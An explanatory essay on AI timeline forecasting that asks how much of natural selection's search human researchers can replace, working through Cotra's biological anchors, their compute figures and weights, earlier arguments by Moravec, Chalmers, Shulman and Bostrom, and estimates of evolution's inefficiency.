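# Whether human research effort substitutes for evolutionary search in AI compute forecasts

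## What would it mean for researchers to replace evolution's search?

Some forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computation it would take to produce a system as capable as a person, and then in which year somebody could afford it. The human brain is the only known example of such a system, so they base their estimates on its history. That history includes a single lifetime of learning and the far longer process of natural selection, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. A forecaster has to decide how much of natural selection's work computers must repeat, and how much of it human researchers can make unnecessary by designing the system themselves. The best-known forecast of this kind is "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors", a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.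 By transformative AI she means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Computation, training and the two loops

The unit in these forecasts is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Forecasters compare amounts of computation by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming that each synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) does the work of one to ten operations when it fires. Over thirty years of growing up, that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI, in a summary of her report, gives about 10^41 FLOP for all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. The two figures differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, and where a forecaster's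 estimate falls between them depends largely on what the forecaster thinks researchers can do.

*Forecasting transformative AI*, by Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, distinguishes two ways to give a computer an ability, programming and training. In programming, a person writes out every step of a task. Nobody knows how to write out the steps for telling a dog from a cat in a photograph, so developers train a neural network, made of many simple connected units, on a million labelled pictures. The network has a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a great many adjustable numbers that start at random values. After each picture, a learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The whole process, from random numbers to finished system, is a training run. Karnofsky describes training as a brute-force and expensive alternative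 to programming, since people don't have to write the instructions but the network needs many examples and therefore a lot of processing power. People still have to supply the architecture and the learning algorithm.

AI development has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is a single training run, in which one system learns. The outer loop is the search over designs for the inner loop, in which researchers try an architecture or a learning algorithm, compare the result with others and keep the better one. Animals have the same two loops. A child's brain learns within one life (inner loop), and natural selection produced brains that can learn this way (outer loop), because genomes that built better brains sometimes left more descendants. Calling natural selection a "search" is figurative, because it had no goal and intelligence was one trait among many.

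The size of the genome suggests why the outer loop produced a learner. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) pointed out that an insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits, enough to specify every connection among a hundred thousand neurons. The human genome holds only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. That is too few to specify the wiring of an adult brain, so experience has to supply much of the rest.

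Writers draw the line between the inner and outer loops in different places. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes uses the example of an AI that plays Pac-Man. He calls the trained player the inner algorithm and gradient descent the outer one, so natural selection corresponds to gradient descent. If the inner loop is instead the whole training run, including gradient descent, natural selection corresponds to the researchers who chose the learning algorithm. The claim that researchers replace evolution's search depends on this second correspondence, which also fits how developers spend their money. Quintin Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the best known use of a given budget is to train one big model, and that splitting it across millions of tiny models with slightly different designs would be wasteful.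 The outer loop therefore consists mostly of people, helped by some smaller trial runs.

### The program that hardware forecasts left out

Suppose a laboratory buys a computer as powerful as a human brain. The computer could run a program equivalent to a human mind, but the laboratory must first find that program. If researchers can judge a candidate design only by letting it learn through a simulated childhood and youth, each trial takes about 10^24 FLOP on Cotra's figures. A thousand trials would take 10^27 FLOP, and a million would take 10^30. The total compute for the search is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to test each one, and it can exceed the compute needed to run the finished program by any margin.

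Cotra told Filan that earlier forecasts from biology, such as those by Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, underestimated this cost. She said these forecasts estimated the brain's computing power, followed the falling price of computation, and predicted human-level AI when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. The resulting dates fell between 2010 and 2030.

She did not mention Moravec in that passage, but his published forecasts fit the description closely. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (a billion instructions per second) to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, and he expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s. He also considered how the program would be produced. In the same article he supposed that factories would train robots' programs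 on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a later account of his own predictions, he recalled a plan from the 1970s in which the growing computer would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". But he based his dates on the hardware needed to run a mind, so they would have been the same if the search had required a million times more computation.

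Moravec gave his reason for treating the search as the easier part in an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He argued that existing machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, which forced researchers to look for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. With more computing power, they could run the competing schemes, compare them and improve the best. This reasonably explains why hardware helps with the outer loop, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many schemes researchers would have to try.

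Kurzweil is a less clear case. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) says that Kurzweil based his prediction of human-level AI by 2030 on an estimate of when people could emulate an entire brain, meaning simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. If so, Kurzweil's answer to where the program comes from was that people would copy it from a brain. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates overoptimistic. He himself thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

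### Three meanings of "substitute"

The statement that researchers can substitute for evolution covers three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The boldest claim is that human thought replaces the outer loop's computation. Researchers work out how learning should go and write down the algorithm, so the computer only has to run the inner loop. Cotra's lifetime anchor, which counts the computation one brain performs while growing up, corresponds to complete success at this. She described it to Filan as the case in which researchers manage to "write down the baby's development algorithm". Supporting the claim would require a record of researchers finding good learning algorithms after few trials.

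Researchers could also keep the search but reduce the computation it needs. They would still test many candidates by computer, but they would decide what varies, how to score the results and what to leave out. For instance, they could skip the evolution of the molecules that supply cells with energy, because computers run on electricity. Cotra's genome anchor, the estimate for a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, is an example of this approach. Epoch AI explains that it assumes researchers could use gradients to search the space of designs far more efficiently than natural selection did. Cotra places it conceptually halfway between writing down the baby's algorithm and redoing all of evolution's work. The relevant evidence is about waste in natural selection and the performance of automated searches, and we learn little about either from a brilliant researcher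 who doesn't use search at all.

Finally, researchers can copy what evolution has already found, either completely, by emulating a brain, or partly, by borrowing a single principle from neuroscience. They have to measure the brain and run the copy, but they don't have to repeat the search. This could save as much computation as the boldest claim implies. However, taking an algorithm from the brain does not show that people would have found it unaided, so a forecaster who counts it as human design is crediting researchers with evolution's work.

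Real research mixes all of these, and the boundary between thinking and searching is not sharp. In his 1976 essay, Moravec described human culture as essentially the same kind of search as biological evolution, with people trying many possibilities, selecting the best and combining successes from different lines of work. He thought the two differed in technique, since people guide their trials by predicting how simple situations will turn out. He added that biological evolution "has had a massive head start".

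Moravec also explained how such a search can be feasible even though the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of components. With ten options for each of twelve components, there are 10^12 complete designs. A designer who settles the components in four groups of three, testing each group separately, examines 4 × 10^3, or 4,000, combinations, plus some effort to plan the stages. The result is usually less efficient than the best possible design. Researchers cannot claim the smaller search as an advantage over evolution, because on Moravec's account evolution also worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. An advantage for researchers has to come from better choices about what to try at each stage.

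### The two arguments from evolution

Moravec and Chalmers both took the evolution of intelligence as grounds for optimism about AI. Moravec compared AI with flight: birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and people then surpassed them within a few decades. He generalized that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". Chalmers argued from two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do so, people can produce AI before long. He supported the second by observing that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should be much faster.

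Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, replied that two arguments are at work here. Both of them start from the same two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

"Non-hard" here means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, so that most planets with life also develop intelligence. The second premise is open to doubt, because people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet however rare it was elsewhere (an observation selection effect). This section assumes for now that the premise is true.

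What Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty then continues:

3. If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

These premises imply that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. The argument does not specify whether they will do it by reasoning, searching or copying.

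Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth premise. The argument depends mainly on the third, which is a claim about engineers. The fossil record and the genome may show how hard a problem was for natural selection, but not how AI researchers compare with natural selection as problem solvers. Optimism about researchers may well be justified, but, as Shulman and Bostrom insist, the support for it must come from outside the evolutionary argument, which would otherwise be partly circular.

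Too much optimism about researchers creates a different problem, because it makes the appeal to evolution unnecessary, or "otiose", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. Someone who believes that AI researchers can solve even problems that would be extremely difficult for blind evolution already expects machine intelligence, and would still expect it if the second premise turned out false. Someone who thinks researchers are much worse than natural selection at this kind of problem will reject the third premise. Evolution's success can change the mind only of someone between these extremes, who thinks researchers can probably manage what was fairly easy for evolution but may well fail at what was very hard for it.

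Chalmers tries to supply the missing premise with his remark about forethought, but the argument is incomplete. Evolution lacked foresight but had enormous populations and a very long time. To conclude that people will be faster, one has to show that their foresight outweighs evolution's advantage in scale. Chalmers also acknowledged that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date". Moravec's comparison with flight is better support in one respect, because it is evidence about engineers, but it is a single case, and one in which the engineers succeeded.

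The second argument, which Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, seems at first to avoid the difficulty. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that match, on a human timescale, the cumulative selecting power of natural selection in our ancestry. A genetic algorithm is a program that varies a population of candidates, scores them and breeds from the best. If the claim is true, such programs should be able to produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence. Researchers would have to provide the computers and a suitable test, but they would not need to understand intelligence.

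Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation of evolution would be far out of reach even if computing power grew at the historical rate for another century. An argument that relies on simulating evolution therefore depends on "efficiency gains from clever search", which researchers would have to design. They did not claim to know how large these gains would be. Without such an estimate, they wrote, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which rests on a premise about the ability of engineers.

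The same premise appears in discussions of Cotra's forecast. Her evolution anchor estimates the compute for the whole search by assuming that researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Karnofsky calls this "very conservative", arguing that machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. He may be right, but that is a judgement about human methods, and we can't confirm it from the fact that intelligence evolved.

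## How large a saving do the forecasts assume?

The best-known forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), assigns probabilities to six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors, about the computation needed to train a transformative model. The highest anchor counts all the computation of evolution, and the lowest starts from the computation of a single childhood, so we can read the anchors as different assumptions about how much of evolution's search computers must repeat. The forecast contains no single figure for how much of that search researchers can replace.

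All six anchors assume the architectures and learning algorithms of 2020, plus whatever researchers could add in about two to five years of trying. Human research therefore affects the forecast in two ways. The quality of existing methods determines which anchor is most accurate, and later discoveries lower the compute requirement each year, which Cotra counts separately as algorithmic progress. The savings calculated in this section concern the methods of 2020.

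### The evolution anchor

For this anchor, Cotra supposes that human-designed methods save very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. She estimates the computation required by multiplying the time since nervous systems appeared by the typical rate of computation inside them.

Animals separated from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the other factor she looked at nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assigned each worm 10^4 FLOP/s. At that rate 10^21 worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24, which is about the same. But humans were rare or absent for nearly all of the period, while animals with tiny nervous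 systems were probably always plentiful, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra says these are rough guesses. In her interview with Filan she used 1.2 billion years instead of 600 million, but a factor of two hardly matters at this scale.

A more important choice was to centre the probability distribution exactly on 10^41, which implies no saving in the median case. Cotra believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations. She left the figure alone partly because she might have missed some computation, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of early animals, and she described this as "an easy fudge". She also noticed that reducing the figure by several orders of magnitude would make this anchor require less computation than one of her estimates for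 ordinary neural networks. That seemed wrong to her, since the evolution anchor assumes that researchers' search methods turn out worse than gradient descent. The figure therefore combines a count of past computation with a deliberately pessimistic view of researchers.

### The lifetime anchor

The lowest estimate starts from the 10^24 FLOP that one brain uses while growing up (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years). It includes no compute for evolution's work in finding the infant's learning algorithm.

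Summaries of the report give different figures for this anchor. Epoch AI, for example, attributes 10^27 FLOP directly to the brain's processing speed and then gives a median of 10^28. In the report, 10^24, 10^27 and 10^28 are successive steps in one calculation.

Cotra first multiplied the brain's figure by about 1,000, because existing systems learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had processed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, a program from 2019 that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. An inefficient architecture also needs a larger network, which requires both more computation per second and more data. Cotra added that manufactured objects tend to require far more resources to produce than their natural counterparts.

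Another of Cotra's reasons is that babies may be born with evolved expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Researchers would need some trial and error to build these into a machine, or the machine would need extra training to acquire them. The estimate therefore includes part of evolution's outer loop, even in the scenario that was meant to leave it out. Cotra chose three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not use a formula to derive the number from these reasons.

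Cotra raised the median of the lifetime distribution from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP based on existing AI systems rather than on brains. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it. Cotra therefore ruled out all values below 10^23 and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, which removed about 30% of the distribution.

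Filan asked whether the choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors was the old dispute in psychology about how much of the mind is inborn. Cotra replied that the lifetime anchor would not necessarily be right even if people learn nearly everything from experience. They might be born with few specific beliefs but a very efficient way of learning, which evolution might have needed a long time to find. Evidence that children learn a lot is evidence about learning within a lifetime (the inner loop), and does not show how hard the learning algorithm was to discover.

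### The genome anchor

Cotra places the genome anchor halfway between the lifetime and evolution anchors. She told Filan that researchers would still have to search for a design, but they could do it about as efficiently as developers train ordinary networks.

The idea behind it is that natural selection never searched through all possible brains. It searched through genomes, which are small, and each genome directed the growth of a large brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra gives the model 7.5 × 10^8 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. Each piece of feedback takes about five years on average, because selection judged animals by whether they survived and reproduced. With one piece of feedback per parameter, a simplification she uses elsewhere, the calculation is:

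10^16 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 parameters ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Her full calculation, which uses a fitted relationship between a model's size and its need for data, has a median of about 3 × 10^33.

Taken literally, this is a demanding claim about researchers. An ordinary network performs one to a hundred operations per parameter each time it runs, whereas this model would need millions. Researchers would have to design a scheme that expands a small set of numbers into a brain-sized network, either by learning how genes do it or by inventing something as good. Nobody knows whether gradient descent could search such a space. Cotra doubted that researchers could manage this soon.

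She found another reading more plausible, in which an ordinary network might need slow feedback for only some of what it learns, and the genome's size might indicate how much. The saving would then come from learning most things through quick feedback, and nobody would have to imitate the genome.

Cotra also tested the genome anchor against experience. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and mice can learn new behaviour. If the anchor were right, training a model smaller than a mouse brain to pick up unfamiliar video games in about an hour would have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Various attempts had failed to produce such a model, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. The test shows that researchers in 2020 lacked a suitable design, but not how much computation they would need once they had one.

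### The neural network anchors

The remaining three anchors are estimates for a standard neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. They differ only in the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change helped or hurt. The short horizon ranges from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks, and the long from there to about 32 years. Karnofsky says these anchors drive most of the combined forecast.

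Cotra's long-horizon anchor keeps the slow feedback of natural selection but replaces random variation with gradient descent. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She considered it fairly unlikely that researchers would write such a learning algorithm by hand, since gradient descent had been in use for decades without a dramatic improvement in how much it learns from each example. She expected researchers to use meta-learning instead, in which gradient descent searches for a network that has its own, better way of learning. Comparing two such networks might take months or years, as long as one generation did in our ancestry.

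Cotra mostly assumes that computers will still do the searching and that researchers will give them a better search method, so her forecast depends less on human insight than it might appear to. The lifetime anchor is the only one in which she gives much of the credit to people who write the learning algorithm themselves.

Human help can also shorten horizons. A supervisor can reward an action immediately because she knows where it leads, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefit appears. Researchers can break a long task into short ones. Natural selection had nobody to do either. But horizons could instead be short because the most valuable work never needed long planning, or because skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. Then the computation would fall for reasons that have little to do with whether researchers search better than evolution.

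### The savings in numbers

The table divides 10^41 by the median of each anchor. Cotra does not calculate these ratios herself, so they are inferences from her figures.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Ratio of 10^41 to the median | Orders of magnitude saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10^24 | none | 10^17 | 17 |
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10^28 | 5% | 10^13 | 13 |
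| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 10^10 | 10 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 × 10^7 | 7.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 3 × 10^6 | 6.5 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 10^3 | 3 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| None of these | above 10^41 | 10% | below 1 | none |

The weights come from Cotra's own text. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights. It also rounds the genome anchor to 10^33, which makes its saving eight orders of magnitude.

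If we add up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total passes 50% in the medium-horizon row. Cotra's central estimate therefore implies a saving of six or seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of a few million. She told Filan that her combined estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, so this saving is the middle of a very wide range.

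The ratio is easiest to interpret for the lifetime and genome anchors, which correspond to definite claims about how much of the search researchers can avoid. For the neural network anchors, it also depends on the assumed size of the network, the amount of data it needs and the horizon. If each synapse performed only a tenth of the computation Cotra assumes, the evolution anchor would fall by a factor of ten, but the neural network anchors would fall by a factor of about 60, because a smaller network also needs less data. The apparent saving would therefore grow about sixfold, even though nobody had found a better way to search.

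### Why Cotra chose these weights

Cotra began with the anchor that required the most computation and gave a 90% probability that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Machine learning had already made good progress on abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's training used less computation than the nervous systems of evolving animals performed in one second. If researchers' methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as a tiny jellyfish-like animal. This is good evidence of some saving on particular skills, but weaker evidence about the ability to learn new skills quickly, which is what Cotra thought evolution had spent so long on.

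She could see a case for a 25% chance, but not a 50% chance, that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little. She then assigned 80% probability to the long-horizon anchor or one that requires less computation.

She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because, as she told Filan, it "would require a real break from how machine learning works". Developers had trained many models on many tasks, and the models had always needed more experience than people did. She was not persuaded by the argument that a whole childhood would be different because a learner might master the basics and then direct its own learning.

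She had a similar objection to the genome anchor. The anchor seemed to call for a two-level search, in which one program finds a design and the design then learns. She looked into existing attempts, such as automated searches for network architectures, and they did not seem to have worked very well.

Cotra also argued that if transformative AI cost $1 million to train, a company would very likely have trained it already. At $30 billion she drew no conclusion either way, and between those two prices she lowered the probabilities more for lower prices. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that this adjustment almost ruled out their view in advance.

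The argument is reasonable for the methods of 2020, which is how Cotra used it. It has less force against the claim that researchers could eventually write down an infant's learning algorithm. If that algorithm depends on an idea nobody has had, a company with a billion dollars could not have bought it, and we can't infer from the absence of a product how much computation the idea would save. The forecast can count such discoveries only as algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the anchors that required less computation were already closer to the best possible, so she gave them less room to improve. She admitted to Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" when she chose where progress would stop.

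Most of the criticism she received was about the weights she gave the anchors, and few people told her that an anchor was in the wrong place. Some thought the lifetime anchor would work, while others thought anything smaller than the evolution anchor probably wouldn't. On her adjusted figures, these two groups differ by thirteen orders of magnitude on how much compute the same researchers would need with the same machines. She called the weighting the most "subjective and fraught" part of the exercise.

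Karnofsky leans towards the optimists. He finds it hard to rule out that ingenuity will produce transformative AI far more efficiently than the brute-force training in Cotra's calculations, although he kept his own dates close to hers. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, describes the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the computation needed for artificial general intelligence, and notes that it contributes only 10% to the weighted average.

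### What the saving does to the dates

To turn orders of magnitude into years, we need to know how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, one order of magnitude takes 1/log10(g) years.

In a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with later events. He reports that Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 assessment. Alexander attributes most of the difference to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year and which was about 200% in Epoch AI's data.

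One order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under one year at 10.7-fold. The next table applies these rates to some of the savings above.

| Saving removed from the forecast | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude (long horizon) | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 6.5 (medium horizon) | 11.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 8 (genome, rounded) | 14.4 years | 7.8 years |
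| 17 (lifetime, before adjustment) | 30.6 years | 16.5 years |

If researchers' methods were a few million times less efficient than Cotra's central estimate implies, transformative AI would arrive only six to twelve years later. As long as exponential growth continues, even large mistakes about evolution change the forecast date relatively little.

Cotra did not expect growth in affordable training compute to continue indefinitely. She told Filan that spending on a training run might rise from $1 billion to about $1 trillion, or three orders of magnitude, and that hardware might improve by six more over the following 80 years. In 2020, at an optimistic 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1 billion bought 10^26 FLOP. Nine more orders of magnitude would give about 10^35 FLOP, enough for the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network. The long-horizon network would need a further factor of 1,000 from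 better algorithms, and the evolution anchor a factor of a million. For the expensive anchors, the saving therefore affects whether anyone can afford the training run this century. If the requirement is above the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that transformative AI will not arrive before 2100.

This qualifies one of Alexander's findings. He reports on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra had done similar checks and told Filan that giving all the anchors equal weight, or using only the three neural network anchors, barely changed the median date, although equal weights considerably changed the probabilities for the first five to ten years.

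The result shows that her weights are balanced around the middle. The efficiency of researchers may still matter, because the anchor that remains already includes a saving of six or seven orders of magnitude. Using only the evolution anchor gives a very different date from using only the lifetime anchor.

But Alexander is right that the growth rate mattered more for this forecast. GPT-3's training run, at about 10^23 FLOP, is roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. An error of five or six orders of magnitude in estimating evolution's search would shift the forecast by the same ten years. Much of the extra growth came from better algorithms, so Cotra seems to have underestimated researchers mainly in how quickly they would improve on the methods of 2020.

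### Later forecasting models

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. According to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's growth rates moved it to 2030. Davidson's model takes the compute required for training as an input, which can come from biology or any other source, and calculates when developers will reach it. Any assumption about how well researchers replace evolution's search is therefore implicit in that input.

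Other recent forecasters don't use the number. Alexander mentions the AI Futures team, which guessed that AI systems would begin serious self-improvement once they could complete tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. A threshold based on task length doesn't require an estimate of evolution's computation. None of the 2025 and 2026 work that Alexander discusses relies on a new estimate of that computation, though Crox's recalculation still uses a model derived from Cotra's.

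Alexander also uses task lengths to judge the neural network anchors. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found systems moving from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours, with day-long tasks not far off. He rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI could already do most tasks of that length without being transformative.

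But Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback during training, which is different from the length of the tasks it can do. A system that learned mainly from quick feedback and could then work for hours would be evidence that short horizons are enough. Cotra told Filan in advance that if models learned long tasks with less compute than their apparent horizon implied, she would move weight towards the short-horizon anchor. On her figures, a complete move from the medium to the short horizon would add another 3.5 orders of magnitude to the saving. To decide how far to move, a forecaster would need to know what kind of feedback produced the skill, which can't be learned from task length alone.

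## How wasteful was natural selection as a search for intelligence?

Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP includes computation that contributed nothing to intelligence. If most of the total was waste, researchers could repeat the search with much less computation, even without understanding how intelligence works. There are good reasons to think that a lot of it was waste, but it is hard to estimate how much.

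### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made an estimate in 2012, eight years before Cotra's. They counted neurons, starting with insects, which dominate the animal biomass on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly has 100,000, and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom erred on the high side and gave every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiplied this by ten, to 10^25, to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Humans make no difference to the result, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

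They then imagined a computer that simulates all these neurons through a billion years of evolution and finishes in one year. The speed it needs depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron is. The last column of this table shows the product of their figures.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a billion years in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
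| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) model | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Detailed model that divides each neuron into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end should apparently be 10^34. The correction slightly strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds fifteen orders of magnitude, which is just enough to reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

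A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range gives a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 is close to the lower end, although she counted worms. The range spans ten orders of magnitude entirely because of uncertainty about how much of a neuron's detail matters, which has little to do with how well natural selection searched.

### Where the waste was

The largest inefficiency on Shulman and Bostrom's list is probably that natural selection favoured whatever helped animals leave descendants, and greater intelligence often didn't. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of the selection also acted on unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites, which kept evolving in response. An engineer running an evolutionary program could score the candidates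 on tests of intelligence alone.

Natural selection could also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than all its near variants but worse than some distant alternative. An engineer could notice that progress had stopped and increase the amount of variation, or could set gradually harder tests so that there was always a small improvement to reward. Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection kept producing mutations that had reliably been lethal before. It also did not use statistical similarities among mutations to predict the effects of one from the effects of another.

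We can't simply add up these wastes, because the estimate counts neural activity and some of them involve very little. An embryo that dies of a lethal mutation before growing a brain contributes almost nothing to the total, so avoiding such mutations would barely reduce it. Selection for disease resistance contributed more to the total, because the brains of all the animals involved were active throughout their lives, even if the survivors differed from the rest mainly in their immune systems.

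Cotra's report adds two sources of waste. The first is that populations were as large as their food supply and habitat allowed, which was probably far larger than the search needed. Models of sexual populations support this, because in them the speed of adaptation grows in proportion to population size only while the population is small, and then grows roughly with its logarithm. A trillionfold increase in new beneficial mutations per generation, from a million to 10^18, would make adaptation only about three times faster. The 10^21 nematodes in Cotra's calculation also belong to many separate species, so most were not contributing to the same search.

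Her other addition is that natural selection is noisy. Whether an animal leaves descendants depends heavily on luck, whereas researchers could design cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. In the standard model of population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it disappears by chance while it is still rare, and the population has to wait for it to occur again. A programmer could test a promising variant several times and keep a copy.

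Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such inefficiencies could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying how many. They wrote that, for all they knew, the saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Reducing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by these amounts gives 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16 FLOP. The last figure can't be right, because it equals about ten seconds of activity in a single human brain, and a search must at least test the design it ends up with. That test takes 10^24 FLOP if it is a complete human upbringing. Shulman and Bostrom's largest saving makes sense only near the top of their own range of estimates, where a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would still leave 3 × 10^26 FLOP. They suggest that a good test might need far fewer operations than a natural lifespan, but nobody knows how short a test of general intelligence could be.

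### Limits on the speed of selection

Another approach is to calculate the maximum rate at which selection could improve a genome. Theorists measure this in bits, where one bit of selection eliminates half of the possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, uses the example of two parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, only 2 of the 16 will reproduce. Halving 16 three times leaves 2, so this is 3 bits of selection.

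Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general version of this limit he first derived in 1995. If couples have N offspring on average, a species can gain no more than about log2(N/2) bits per generation over the long term, which again gives 3 bits for 16 children. He counts only information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. All traits share the limit, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

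This implies that little of the human brain's design is recent. Two million years is about 100,000 generations of 20 years each, so the brain could have gained at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Worden concludes that this new information must be very small compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. But the number of bits indicates only how specific the changes were. Finding them could still take a great deal of search if nearly every alternative fails.

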